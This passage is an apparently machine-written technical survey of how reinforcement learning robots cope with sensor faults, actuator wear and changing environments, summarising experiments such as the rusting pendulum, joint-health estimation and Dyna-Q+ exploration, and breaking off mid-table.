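A robot that has learned to hold the edge at a reading of 50 will keep doing so and collect 0.5 per step while driving ten pixels off the line. On a straight track, its stored transitions still predict its new readings and rewards almost perfectly, so Q-learning has no error to correct and the experimenter sees a flat reward curve. If a separate camera above the track supplied the reward, a reading of 50 would earn 0.3 and a reading of 60 would earn 0.5, and the robot could learn to hold the edge at 60.

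Dirt on the lens could do more damage. The image processing relies on the line being darker than the floor. If it detected a dark speck in the middle of the lens as the line, the robot would receive a reward close to 0.5 for driving anywhere, and the episode would never end.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study such errors in general. One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. They prove that if the corruption can take any form, no agent can be sure of doing well. Rewards in the proof lie between 0 and 1. For any world with true rewards r(s), there is another with true rewards 1 − r(s), in which corruption cancels the reversal and makes the observed rewards the same. An agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards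 in the two add up to 1 at every step. Since it can do better in one only by doing worse in the other, every agent's worst-case shortfall from the best policy is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Real sensor faults are rarely that arbitrary, and some knowledge about them makes the problem easier. Everitt and colleagues consider places where the designers have ensured the reward is correct, such as a laboratory, and sources that provide information about a state's reward from outside that state. They also examine agents that choose at random among well-rewarded options instead of always taking the one with the highest observed reward, which can help when good states greatly outnumber corrupted ones. For the line follower, an occasional run under a calibrated overhead camera would expose the slip.

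### Deliberate and gradual faults

An experimenter who breaks a sensor deliberately knows what the fault is and when it began. The data can then be divided into before and after, and a second run without the fault shows how much of the fall in performance the fault caused. When a sensor wears out in service, nobody knows exactly when the fault began. The agent's policy, exploration and other hardware may have changed over the same months, so a fall in performance has several possible causes.

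How well an agent handles a sudden fault is also a poor predictor of how well it handles a slow one. Suppose the robot in the corridor can occasionally measure its bias against the wall, and each time it moves its estimate 1% of the way towards the measured value. If the true bias jumps by 10 centimetres, the estimate is still off by 3.7 centimetres after 100 measurements and takes 459 measurements to come within 0.1 centimetres. If the bias instead grows by 0.001 centimetres between measurements, it also changes by 10 centimetres over 10,000 measurements, but the estimate never lags by more than 0.1 centimetres. Without such measurements, slow drift is at least as dangerous as a sudden fault, because no sudden drop in performance alerts anyone to it.

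Simulated drift can combine a known onset with gradual change. In *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026), the relation between states and measurements starts to drift at time step 300, while the physics stays fixed. The drift is 63% complete 80 steps later, which is still fast compared with a calibration that drifts over months. The controller adapted its internal model and continued to track its target accurately.

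*Adaptive Drift Compensation for Soft Sensorized Finger Using Continual Learning* (2025) studied real drift in a strain sensor inside a soft robotic finger. Its algorithm briefly retrained the model on new data mixed with some of the old. This training was supervised, so it relied on correct answers that a deployed reinforcement learning agent usually lacks.

Replacing a sensor is a deliberate change that can alter even the number of readings. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) notes that models with a fixed list of inputs adapt badly to such changes. It suggests treating the readings as a set and pairing each one with a description of its physical meaning, location or units, so that a model could interpret a new sensor from that description.

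### Tests on frozen policies

In most recent experiments on sensor faults, researchers train a policy with healthy sensors, freeze it and then corrupt its readings. Ada and colleagues did this with simulated mazes and robots. The sensor readings in each test episode had a different unknown bias, taken from real-world time series, while the physics and the reward stayed the same. In a medium-sized maze, the frozen policy averaged a normalised score of 10.0. Subtracting a forecast of the bias, based on earlier episodes, raised the score to 37.2. Their full method also identified which positions fitted the agent's recent movements, and it reached 74.1. Since the policy never changed, recalibration alone recovered most of the lost performance.

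The forecasts require occasional access to the true past biases. In a separate comparison without that access, the estimates from movement still improved the uncorrected score by 151%. The benefit varied by task, and in a simulated kitchen the full method raised the score only from 13.8 to 21.3.

An agent with several sensors can ignore the bad ones if it can identify them. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) measures surprise as the difference between the internal state an agent predicts before seeing new readings and the state it infers from them. When surprise was unusually high, the agent looked for the subset of sensors that produced the least surprise. In a driving simulator with up to five failed sensors, this preserved performance better than the alternatives, though at least one sensor always worked in these tests.

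This method needs sensor dropout, or hiding some of the sensors at random, during training. Otherwise a missing sensor would itself be surprising. An agent that has never trained with missing readings can also fail outright. When *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) silenced one agent's audio on half of the steps, a baseline that simply joined its inputs succeeded only 30.9% of the time.

Brandt and colleagues tried sensor dropout and two other kinds of robustness training on a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from other sensors. All three made the model more robust to sensor faults but less accurate when the sensors were healthy.

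Testing a frozen policy removes the feedback between faulty data and learning. If training continued, faulty readings would enter the replay buffer and distort the value estimates, which would affect where the agent goes next. Tests with a frozen policy also can't show whether an agent that has adapted to a fault copes after the sensor is repaired.

They may understate the harm. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite cart-pole experiments by Glossop and colleagues (2022) in which noisy observations did considerably more damage during training than at deployment. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's own training runs, even mild observation noise severely impaired SAC on the two harder tasks, making a four-legged robot run and making a humanoid walk.

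### Learning after the fault

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia et al., 2026) presents a controller that keeps learning after its sensors fail. The controller is a group of recurrent networks that first learn to imitate an expert. Each network sees a different random selection of the sensor channels, so a single fault affects only some of the networks. Each network proposes an action and a variance that expresses its uncertainty, and the group's joint action gives more weight to the more certain proposals.

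After every step, each network trains to make the joint action more likely. Networks that are more uncertain receive larger updates, in proportion to 1 − k², where k = v/(v + v_n), v is the variance of the joint action and v_n is the network's own variance. This factor is 0.99 for a network with nine times the joint variance and 0.19 for one with a ninth of it.

In the first test, a joint-angle sensor on a simulated four-legged robot suddenly acquired a bias of 0.1, and the robot could no longer walk. It did not recover with learning switched off. With learning on, groups whose networks each received about 50% or 70% of the channels recovered close to their original performance within 100 episodes. A group whose networks all received every channel did not recover, presumably because the fault affected every network and left no reliable output to follow.

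In the second test, another joint sensor went dead, and a group with 50% visibility recovered only partly. This fits the distinction between recoded and lost information, but the comparison is loose because the two faults affected different joints. In the third test, noise on two channels of a different robot grew steadily with no resets, and the learning controller travelled considerably further before it collapsed.

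Because the method uses no reward, it would also work when the reward depends on the broken sensor. But the networks would learn the wrong action if most of the confident ones were mistaken. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested it on several different faults at once or on a physical robot.

In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) test agents that learn from reward under several kinds of change, including sensor changes. For these, they add a random offset to the observations, keep it fixed during each task, and replace it at each task switch without telling the agent. Other runs change the physics or reverse the actions. Evolution strategies, which improve a network by trying random changes to its weights, had clearly the best balance of learning and remembering in eight of the 18 settings across all these kinds of change. No reinforcement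 learning method was clearly best in any of the 18.

These offsets change abruptly, while Lemmel and colleagues tested growing noise but without learning from reward. A robot in long service would have to learn from reward while its sensors slowly get worse, and this remains largely untested. *MEMBOT* (2025), which proposes a memory-based controller for intermittent sensing, found that few studies had focused even on sensor dropout.

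Repeated changes in how sensors encode the same information can themselves make a network worse at learning. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) tested networks on images whose parts were rearranged in the same way throughout each round, with a new arrangement for the next round. The images lost no information, and a fresh network could have learned any of the arrangements. Plasticity loss was still widespread, and several remedies from other settings failed, some of them doing worse than no remedy. A robot that must often relearn its sensors could therefore lose the ability to do so, even if no fault destroys information.

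## Actuator wear and damage

When an actuator wears or is damaged, the same command produces a different result, so the transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) change. Stored transitions that relied on that actuator no longer match how the robot behaves. The agent can compensate for a mild fault by using different commands, but the loss in performance is permanent if the hardware can no longer produce the motions the task needs.

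### What happens to a command

Research on legged robots mostly covers locked joints and power loss, according to *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026). Other faults are less dramatic but common. *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (Chin, Majidi and Gupta, 2024) quotes a list of problems from a contest for humanoid robots, including friction that varies with dirt and leaking oil, hot actuators, variable delays and ageing materials.

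| Fault | Result of the same command |
|---|---|
| Partial power loss | The motor delivers only a fraction k of the commanded torque, so the joint accelerates less or sags |
| Complete power loss | The joint swings freely, whatever the command |
| Locked joint | The joint stays where it is, whatever the command |
| Friction | Part of the torque goes into overcoming friction, so the joint moves more slowly |
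| Delay | The motion comes late, so the next state depends on earlier commands |
| Heat | The motion is nearly normal until the motor reaches its temperature limit and shuts down |

Delay and heat also make the state incomplete. If commands take effect one step late, the next state depends on the previous command, not the current one. If the agent ignores its previous command, the dynamics it observes depend on its behaviour policy, as in the bell example. Adding that command to the state solves this. A hot motor and a cold one may respond alike now but differently in a minute, and only their temperature distinguishes them.

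Chin and colleagues describe three ways dynamics can change: gradual trends, such as wear or heat build-up; sudden jumps, such as damage; and cycles, such as those between day and night. They count repairs among the jumps. A repair can make old data accurate again, but an agent that has adapted to the fault may perform poorly on the repaired hardware.

### Slow wear and sudden failure

Suppose a robot of mass m drives up a ramp. Its speed v changes according to

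m · dv/dt = k·u − b·v − F

where u is the commanded force, k the fraction of it that the motor delivers, b the friction and F the pull of gravity down the ramp. The robot settles at the speed (k·u − F)/b. With a fixed command of 10 newtons, F = 6 and b = 4, a ten-metre climb takes the following times, leaving out the brief acceleration at the start:

| Fraction of force delivered, k | Speed (m/s) | Time to the top |
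|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 s |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 13 s |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 20 s |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 40 s |
| 0.6 | 0 | Never |

The force falls steadily, but the first tenth of the loss adds only three seconds to the climb, while the last tenth prevents the robot from finishing it. An operator who records only whether the robot arrives within a minute will see every run succeed until k drops below about 0.67, and every run fail after that.

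Whether learning helps depends on how much force the motor has in reserve. If the motor accepts commands of up to 20 newtons, an agent can restore its original speed at k = 0.5 by doubling the command, and it can keep climbing until k falls to 0.3. If 10 newtons is already the maximum, no policy can get this robot up the ramp at k = 0.6.

Overheating follows the same pattern in real robots. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) studied the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that shuts down when any of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C. Motor heat grows mainly with the square of the torque, and temperatures rise over tens of minutes. Carrying five kilograms on its back and using a conventional learned policy, the robot walked at one metre per second for 19 minutes and then stopped.

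Reinforcement learning handles such slow effects poorly because training episodes last only seconds. An extra 10 watts of heating warms a motor by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but raises its eventual steady temperature by roughly 20 degrees. Ségas and colleagues therefore calculated the steady temperatures from each gait's torques and joint speeds, and penalised the highest ones during training. The resulting policy has no temperature input, but the robot walked for 174 minutes, until its battery ran out, and its hottest motor stayed 14 degrees below the limit.

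Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, gave the policy the motor temperatures as inputs instead. With the usual policy, a smaller robot carrying three kilograms stopped after about seven minutes because one knee motor overheated. With their policy, it walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery was empty. The weights of both heat-saving policies stayed fixed during these walks. The robot's own gait causes the heating, which makes it an active change in Khetarpal and colleagues' sense, so a policy can prevent the fault instead of adapting to it. This worked because the designers knew the temperature limit and could model the heating in advance.

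### The Rusting Pendulum

Behdin and colleagues built a simulation in which friction grows throughout the agent's life. The agent applies a torque A to a rod that hinges at one end, and tries to swing it upright and hold it there. With θ as the angle from upright and θ̇ as the angular velocity, each step of length Δt follows

θ̇(t+1) = θ̇(t) + [ (3g/2l) sin θ(t) + (3/ml²) A(t) − b(t) θ̇(t) ] Δt

where g is gravity and m and l are the rod's mass and length. The last term in the bracket is the rust. In the standard version of this task, the motor is too weak to lift the rod directly, so the agent has to build up speed by swinging it back and forth. Rust removes speed in proportion to the speed already gained, which makes this harder. The reward is −(θ² + 0.1 θ̇² + 0.001 A²), or about −9.9 per step for a rod that hangs still and close to 0 for one that balances.

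The damping b(t) grows roughly with the square of time, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. One agent learned continually with a version of SARSA that used a constant step size, in a single episode of 250,000 steps without resets. Behdin and colleagues saved its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the saved copies without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the continual learner. On the rusting pendulum, the later copies got worse as friction grew because they had not learned the larger torques now needed. The continual learner stayed close to the best possible performance.

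The quadratic schedule makes policies become outdated increasingly quickly. If the damping starts at zero and noise is ignored, it increases fifteen times as much between steps 210,000 and 240,000 as in the first 30,000 steps. A retraining interval that is short enough early on can therefore be much too long later.

Behdin and colleagues repeated the comparison 30 times and plotted every run and the mean. They left out confidence intervals because these "did not accurately capture the distribution of failure modes". A confidence interval shows how precisely the runs determine the mean. If some runs keep the rod up and others drop it, the mean may not describe any of them. Behdin and colleagues also concede that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

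The frozen copies had trained only on the friction levels they had encountered before being frozen. The experiment did not include a fixed policy trained on the whole range of friction, or one that could infer the current friction from the rod's recent motion. It therefore shows that a policy trained when the joint was less rusty stops working, but not that every fixed policy must fail. The test also favours the continual learner because, apart from noise, the rust never recedes, so forgetting how to handle a clean joint does not hurt its performance.

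### Relearning after damage

Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, let an agent decide when to start learning again. They used DreamerV3, which trains a world model, a network that predicts future observations and rewards. The policy then trains mostly on these predictions, so it needs less real experience.

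After training, the agent stops learning and keeps comparing predictions with events. For each observed quantity x, it calculates the average error over the next 15 steps:

e(t) = (1/15) Σ | predicted x(t+i) − actual x(t+i) |, summed over i = 1 to 15

It averages this over all quantities and does the same for the reward. If either average moves more than three standard deviations from its running mean, the agent starts fine-tuning both the world model and the policy. It trains only on transitions recorded after the change, because earlier ones may no longer be accurate. It stops when the reward, the prediction errors and several internal measures of learning have settled.

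The first test used a simulated two-legged walker. At step 5,000, Domberg and Schildbach picked one joint at random and halved its gear ratio, so that each command produced half the torque. The walker began to lose its balance, and the prediction errors triggered fine-tuning. Within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, most measures were close to their old values. On average over ten runs, the reward stayed slightly lower than before because the walker still tripped occasionally. The effect of the damage varied widely because the walker hardly needed some of the joints.

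The second test used a detailed simulation of ANYmal, a four-legged robot common in industry. After 25 million steps of training, the robot's right hind leg lost two thirds of its maximum joint speed. The robot stumbled and sometimes fell, but its gait steadied after an average of about 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In one further run, the measures never settled and the agent eventually stopped adapting.

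The third test moved a policy from simulation to a real one-tenth-scale car. The car drove jerkily and crashed at first. Its driving steadied after about eight minutes, and its reward reached the simulated level after roughly 40,000 steps. Domberg and Schildbach then put socks on the rear wheels. The reward fell by about 20% as the car spun out in corners, until the policy learned to drive slightly slower. The average prediction error barely rose, but the error for the car's rotation had a clear peak. Averaging over many quantities can therefore hide a fault that affects only one of them.

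The car tests show that the method works on real hardware, but neither test involved a damaged motor. Smaller differences between machines can also reduce performance. In *Physical Atari* (2026), robots learned to play six video games, and each policy did measurably worse on a second, identically built robot than on the one it learned on. Further learning on the second robot improved performance.

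### Estimating the health of each joint

An alternative is to train for many faults in advance and let the policy work out which one it has. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give every joint j a health value h between 0 and 1 and simulate wear as

executed command(j) = h(j) × intended command(j)

During training, the simulator draws health values at random. A network called HealthNet learns to estimate them from the last ten steps of observations and commands, and the policy receives the estimates as extra inputs. A joint with a health value of 0.6 can still do useful work, and the policy can learn to use it less without abandoning it. The weights do not change after training.

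The table compares this method with two other policies, one trained only on healthy joints and one trained on the same faults but given no estimate. All results are for damaged joints. The first three rows show average rewards, and the last shows success rates.

| Task | Healthy training | Fault training, no estimate | Fault training with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
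| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie (two-legged robot), flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Robot arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Training with faults helped little by itself, perhaps because one way of moving can't suit every combination of weak joints. Part of the advantage in the last column may come from the ten steps of history, which only the full method used. But a version with one health number for the whole robot reached 82% of the full method's performance, which suggests that knowing the state of each joint matters.

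The simulated faults are narrower than the word "health" suggests. On Go2 and Cassie, the policy commands target angles, and a lower health value h moves these targets closer to a default pose. At h = 0, the motor still holds the joint near its default angle, whereas a joint without power would go limp. Zhang and colleagues leave locked joints, delays, wear that changes over time and real hardware to future work.

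Gravina and colleagues scaled the torque itself, so a dead motor in their simulation goes limp. They trained a policy on sudden power loss at random joints, which kept 25% of their torque at first and less as the robot improved. The policy learned to infer hidden information, including the fault, from its last three observations. Most of the benefit came from adding the second observation, probably because two are enough to show whether a joint moved as commanded. The policy kept a real 68-kilogram robot walking on flat ground after a rear knee lost power, with no learning on the robot. In simulation, the robot often switched to walking on three legs after a knee fault.

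*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) uses a fault diagnosis to choose between specialised policies. The specialised policies outperformed single policies of similar size, which may have too little capacity for all the different ways of moving.

Estimation is much faster than relearning. HealthNet needs ten steps of history, while Domberg and Schildbach's walker needed thousands of steps and many stumbles. Recording each joint's health with the transitions would also keep old data usable, because wear would then be part of the state. But estimation requires the designer to anticipate the kind of fault, while relearning does not, as the socks example showed.

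An estimator also depends on the policy's behaviour. If the policy commands zero at a joint estimated to be dead, the executed command is zero whatever the joint's actual health. The estimator may then fail to detect that a technician has repaired the joint.

### Safety during adaptation

An agent that relearns after a fault has to act while its policy is poor. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, tested whether agents respect a speed limit while relearning. They used two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and HalfCheetah, which has one front leg and one back leg. Every million steps they removed the front or back limbs or restored the intact body, for eight million steps in total. The agents earned reward for running forward and incurred a cost whenever they exceeded the limit.

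One agent used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost at each update. Another combined PPO with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method against forgetting. EWC adds a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) Σ F(i) · (θ(i) − θ*(i))²

Here θ(i) is a weight of the network, θ*(i) its value at the end of an earlier task and F(i) an estimate of how much it mattered there, so important weights become harder to change. A third agent, Safe EWC, was the same except that each cost reduced its reward by five times the amount. These are the results for HalfCheetah's intact body, where forgetting is the percentage drop in reward from the end of one visit to the start of the next:

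| Method | Total cost | Forgetting | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 787 | 46.6% | 2,034 |
| PPO with EWC | 25,044 | 26.1% | 4,690 |
| Safe EWC | 680 | 19.6% | 2,693 |

The continual learner forgot less than CPO but far exceeded the speed limit. Its objective did not include that limit, so the violations show only that protecting old skills does not make an agent safe. The difference in forgetting also depended on the fault. Without the back leg, all three agents forgot between 62% and 72%. On Ant, the two EWC agents performed better when they returned to the intact body than when they had left it, because they were still learning to walk.

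Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with eight methods, including plain PPO, in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. On HalfCheetah, PPO's forgetting score (the drop in reward as a share of what the agent had gained by learning) was 0.242 both with and without EWC, while CPO's was 0.588. CPPO-PID, a safe method built on PPO, also scored 0.242, with less than a tenth of plain PPO's cost. These results change the interpretation of the earlier one, because the heavy forgetting now seems to be a weakness of CPO rather than of safe methods in general. Safe EWC again had the lowest cost, and its forgetting score was 0.180.

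A speed limit is an easy test for a damaged robot, because a robot that can hardly move stays under it automatically. The follow-up also tested an undamaged robot arm on changing household tasks, which it had to do without tipping over a coffee mug. CPO's violations jumped when the task changed, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. Safe EWC avoided the jump but completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. In both studies the agents had information about when a change occurred, which a robot with a failing motor might not have.

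### Fixed policies or continued learning

The argument for a fixed policy is that engineers can test it thoroughly before anyone relies on it. It also reacts to a fault at once, whereas a reinforcement learning agent, as Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge, has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. A few falls may damage a heavy robot more than the original fault did. Learning also wears out the hardware. Chin and colleagues trained a knob-turning robot on physical hardware for just over a week, about 125,000 steps, before one of its soft fingers broke at the hinge.

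Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is not a safe default, because it either performs worse as the machine ages or needs people to intervene. Training on simulated faults delays these problems but covers only the faults the designers anticipated. When the reward signal is reliable enough for the policy to keep learning, they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case learning goes wrong.

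Whether a robot needs to keep learning depends largely on whether one policy can handle every condition. Coursey and colleagues found in 2025 that a single policy could cope with milder changes in mass or friction, so they removed whole limbs to make different behaviour necessary. But a robot can sometimes change its behaviour without further learning. Gravina and colleagues' policy contains both a four-legged and a three-legged gait and switches when it infers a fault. Continued learning is needed when none of the policy's existing gaits will work, or when the robot can't identify which one it needs.

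None of these studies compared a fault-trained policy with a relearning one on the same damage. The hardware results for sudden motor failure come from fixed policies, while those for relearning come from a small car and from robots that play video games. For anticipated faults, the evidence currently favors a fixed policy that infers the robot's condition. It is less clear which approach is better for slow mechanical wear, because the Rusting Pendulum is a toy problem and Zhang and colleagues mostly kept health constant within an episode.

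The two approaches can also work together, with a fixed policy keeping the robot upright while learning improves its gait. How long learning should continue depends on the robot's job. Domberg and Schildbach contrast an inspection robot in a factory, which may need to adapt only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, with a rover on another planet, which has to keep adapting even if that strains its hardware further.

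## Changes in the world outside the agent

Even when a robot's sensors and motors work properly, its past experience can stop matching the world because the floor gets wet, the track gains a curve or somebody moves the goal. Such shifts are rare in some applications. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that beat champion players at a racing game without further learning, because the rules and physics stayed much the same from race to race. It contrasts this policy with phone apps that decide when to send health prompts. Technology and society can change considerably within a few years, and the app can't experiment freely because users may delete it if prompts are badly timed.

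### New situations, reversed lessons and speed

Some environment shifts only add new situations, such as a new curve on the track, while others make part of what the agent learned incorrect, such as when a target moves. Roadworks do both when they close one street and open a detour.

Like changes in hardware, shifts in the world can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. An abrupt shift separates data from two different environments, each consistent within itself. During a gradual shift, any stretch of data long enough to learn from comes from several slightly different versions of the environment. When a shift recurs, as with a daily rush hour, old data become accurate again.

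Whether forgetting harms an agent's performance depends on whether earlier tasks return. Kumar and colleagues trained image classifiers on digits with scrambled pixels and labels. Every second task used the same scrambling, and the tasks in between were always new. One agent erased its network and stored data at intervals, so it had to relearn the returning task each time. When tasks lasted 20,000 steps, it did only slightly worse than an agent that erased nothing, because relearning took a small part of that time. With 2,000 steps per task, forgetting reduced its performance more.

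### Three racetracks

The main experiment by Bagus and Gepperth tests adaptation to new situations. Their line follower trained on a straight track, then on one that added left curves, and finally on a slalom with curves both ways. It trained for 50,000 steps, or nearly three hours, on each track, and the learning program had access to the timing of the track changes. After each track, the experimenters switched off learning and exploration and tested the policy on that track.

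The baselines were a table of values and ordinary experience replay. The three competing methods came from supervised continual learning:

- Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) stores examples from each earlier task. Before each update, it checks whether the planned change to the weights would increase the error on any of those tasks. If so, it makes the closest change that would not.
- Averaged GEM (A-GEM) makes a single, cheaper check against the stored examples as a whole.
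- Naive Sample Rehearsal Plus (NSR+) stores the examples with the largest errors and replays them alongside new ones.

In A-GEM, let g be the gradient of the error on the new data and g_ref the gradient on the stored data. If their inner product g · g_ref is negative, a step that reduces the new error would increase the old one. A-GEM then replaces g with

g − [ (g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref) ] g_ref

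For example, if g = (1, −2) and g_ref = (1, 1), the inner product is −1 and the new gradient is (1.5, −1.5). Its inner product with g_ref is zero, so a small step leaves the old error almost unchanged.

The scores below are total rewards per episode for the final policy on each track. A robot that kept the line's edge exactly centred throughout the 5,000-step test would score 2,500.

| Method | Straight | Left curves | Slalom | Total |
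|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of values | −164 | −622 | 18 | −769 |
| Ordinary replay | −57 | −257 | −55 | −369 |
| GEM | 450 | −109 | 274 | 615 |
| A-GEM | 431 | −387 | 316 | 360 |
| NSR+ | 665 | −353 | 305 | 617 |

Bagus and Gepperth conclude that the continual learning methods learn faster than ordinary replay and retain more knowledge. But the straight track, which came before any shift, accounts for about half of GEM's lead over replay, two thirds of A-GEM's and nearly three quarters of NSR+'s. On the second track, the first to test adaptation, A-GEM and NSR+ did worse than ordinary replay.

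In their standard form, GEM and A-GEM have no earlier task to protect on the first track, so their central mechanism can't explain their lead there. The number of updates might explain it, since all three continual learning methods made three updates per step while ordinary replay made one. But each replay update used a batch of 8 or 16 samples, while the other methods used single samples, so the comparison changed the update procedure along with the method. Some averages cover only three runs, and the table shows each method's best settings, which favours methods whose results vary a lot.

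The scores don't measure retention either, because nobody put the robot back on the straight track after the slalom. The later tracks contain straight stretches where the robot needed its old skills, but it had 50,000 steps to relearn them.

Another difficulty is that Bagus and Gepperth restarted exploration with every new track, resetting ε to 1/t at the start of track t (1, 0.5 and 0.33 for the first three tracks). A jump to ε = 0.5 would change the robot's data even if the track stayed the same. Separating the two effects would require one run in which only the track changes and another in which only ε changes.

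They describe the tracks as free of contradictions, meaning that the correct action values for a given sensory state never change. That may be true of the robot's full state, but it is doubtful for the table-based controllers, which receive only the position of the line. Driving ahead when the line is centred keeps it centred on the straight track but sometimes loses it on a track with left curves, so the correct value of that action for that reading falls. As in the bell example, the value is averaged over hidden states, which here are whether or not a curve is ahead.

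### Rewards that reverse

Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent on rewards that directly contradict earlier ones. The agent walks through an endless grid world and collects items. At first a green item earns +1 and a red one −1, and later the two rewards swap. The swap is either abrupt or gradual, and happens every 100,000 or every million steps.

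PPO, which learns only from its recent behaviour, adapted well when the rewards swapped gradually over a million steps and less well when they swapped abruptly. Abrupt swaps every 100,000 steps were the hardest, and gradual swaps at that pace were only slightly easier. Deep Q-learning with a replay buffer failed in all four conditions.

Steinparz and colleagues traced this failure to low exploration and outdated rewards in the buffer. Deep Q-learning recovered from an abrupt swap after a million steps when they restarted exploration at the swap and reduced the buffer to 100,000 or 5,000 transitions. This remedy requires knowing when the swap will happen. In related tests, a buffer that was too small also reduced performance, so the best size depends on how often the world changes.

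In *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Continual Structured Non-Stationarity*, Xie, Harrison and Finn also argue that on-policy methods extend more easily to a changing world than methods that replay old experience. Their method still replays old experience, but adds a hidden variable, inferred from current and past experience, that describes the world's current condition. In their simulations, it performed much better than methods that ignore changes in the world.

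### Changes that go unnoticed

An agent soon notices a reversed reward, because it loses a point for collecting a green item that used to earn one. It may not notice an improvement, such as a shorter route opening while the old one still works, because its predictions along its usual path stay correct and its reward stays the same.

Low exploration makes such a change very hard to discover. With four actions and ε = 0.01, the agent takes any particular non-greedy action with probability 0.01/4, about once in 400 visits. If the new route starts with three such actions in a row, the agent takes all three about once in 400³ = 64 million attempts. At five attempts per second, the first success takes about five months on average.

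Sutton and Barto demonstrate the problem with a maze in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent learns to reach a goal by walking around the left end of a barrier. After 3,000 steps, a gap opens at the right end, creating a shorter path while leaving the old one open. The agent uses Dyna-Q, which remembers the result of each action and trains on these memories between real steps. It never finds the shortcut, because it remembers the right end as closed, and the more it trains on these memories, the less likely it is to go there.

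In a companion maze, where the old path closes and a longer one opens, Dyna-Q stopped receiving rewards, wandered for a while and found the new opening. The shortcut did not interrupt the agent's rewards, so nothing prompted it to search.

### Reasons to check again

Sutton and Barto's solution, Dyna-Q+, makes neglected actions look more attractive. When the agent plans, it replaces the remembered reward r of an action with

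r + κ√τ

where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.01, the bonus is 0.1 after 100 steps and 1 after 10,000. Planning carries the bonus back to earlier states, so the agent can deliberately walk several steps to test a neglected action. It does not have to wait for three unlikely random moves in a row. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut, though the same bonus causes needless detours in a world that never changes.

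How often an agent should recheck an option depends on how long the result will stay useful. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with two coins, where heads earns 1 and tails earns 0. The first coin lands heads 80% of the time. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, but at each step there is a probability q that a new coin, equally likely to be of either type, replaces it. If q is 0.001, an agent that has seen the second coin land tails should stay with the first for a while but eventually try the second again. If q is 0.999, the second coin's last result is almost useless for predicting its next, so the agent should never toss it.

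For small q, a short calculation gives the best interval between checks. A failed check costs 0.8, the reward the agent would have expected from the first coin. If the second coin has become good, the agent loses 0.2 per step until its next check, which is half an interval away on average. With a check every n steps, the expected loss per step is about

0.8/n + 0.05 · q · n

This is smallest at n = 4/√q, so the agent should check about every 126 steps at q = 0.001 and every 1,265 steps at q = 0.00001. If the world changes a hundred times more slowly, the agent should still check a tenth as often.

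Kumar and colleagues found a similar relationship in a world with ten states whose transitions changed at random. Their agent added a small constant to every action value at every step, so the values of neglected actions gradually rose until one of them was the highest. The best constant was larger when the world changed more often. Surprisingly, the best step size was the same at both rates of change.

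A neural network has no separate entry for each action that could record when the agent last tried it. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, therefore draw states at random from the whole state space, regardless of where the agent has been, and move their values towards a baseline b:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − η) Q(s,a) + η b

In a table with η = 0.015, an unvisited entry moves halfway to the baseline b after 46 decay updates. For a network, the equivalent is an extra term in the training loss. In visited states, normal learning counteracts the decay. If b is higher than the values along the agent's usual path, the decay also makes neglected states more attractive to the agent, as in Dyna-Q+.

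Störck and colleagues derive a bound that shows when this kind of forgetting helps. Suppose the correct value changes by at most Δ per step. An estimate last updated τ steps ago can be wrong by up to its original error plus Δτ. Forgetting lowers the bound once this sum exceeds the distance between the baseline and the current correct value. For example, if the original error is zero, Δ is 0.001 and the baseline is off by 5, forgetting lowers the bound only after 5,000 steps.

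They tested the method on six tasks with ten runs each, adding it to deep Q-learning or SAC. These are the average returns over the whole of training:

| Task | Change | Without decay | With decay | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (CartPole) | Weaker push | 98.9 | 394.3 | 475.5 |
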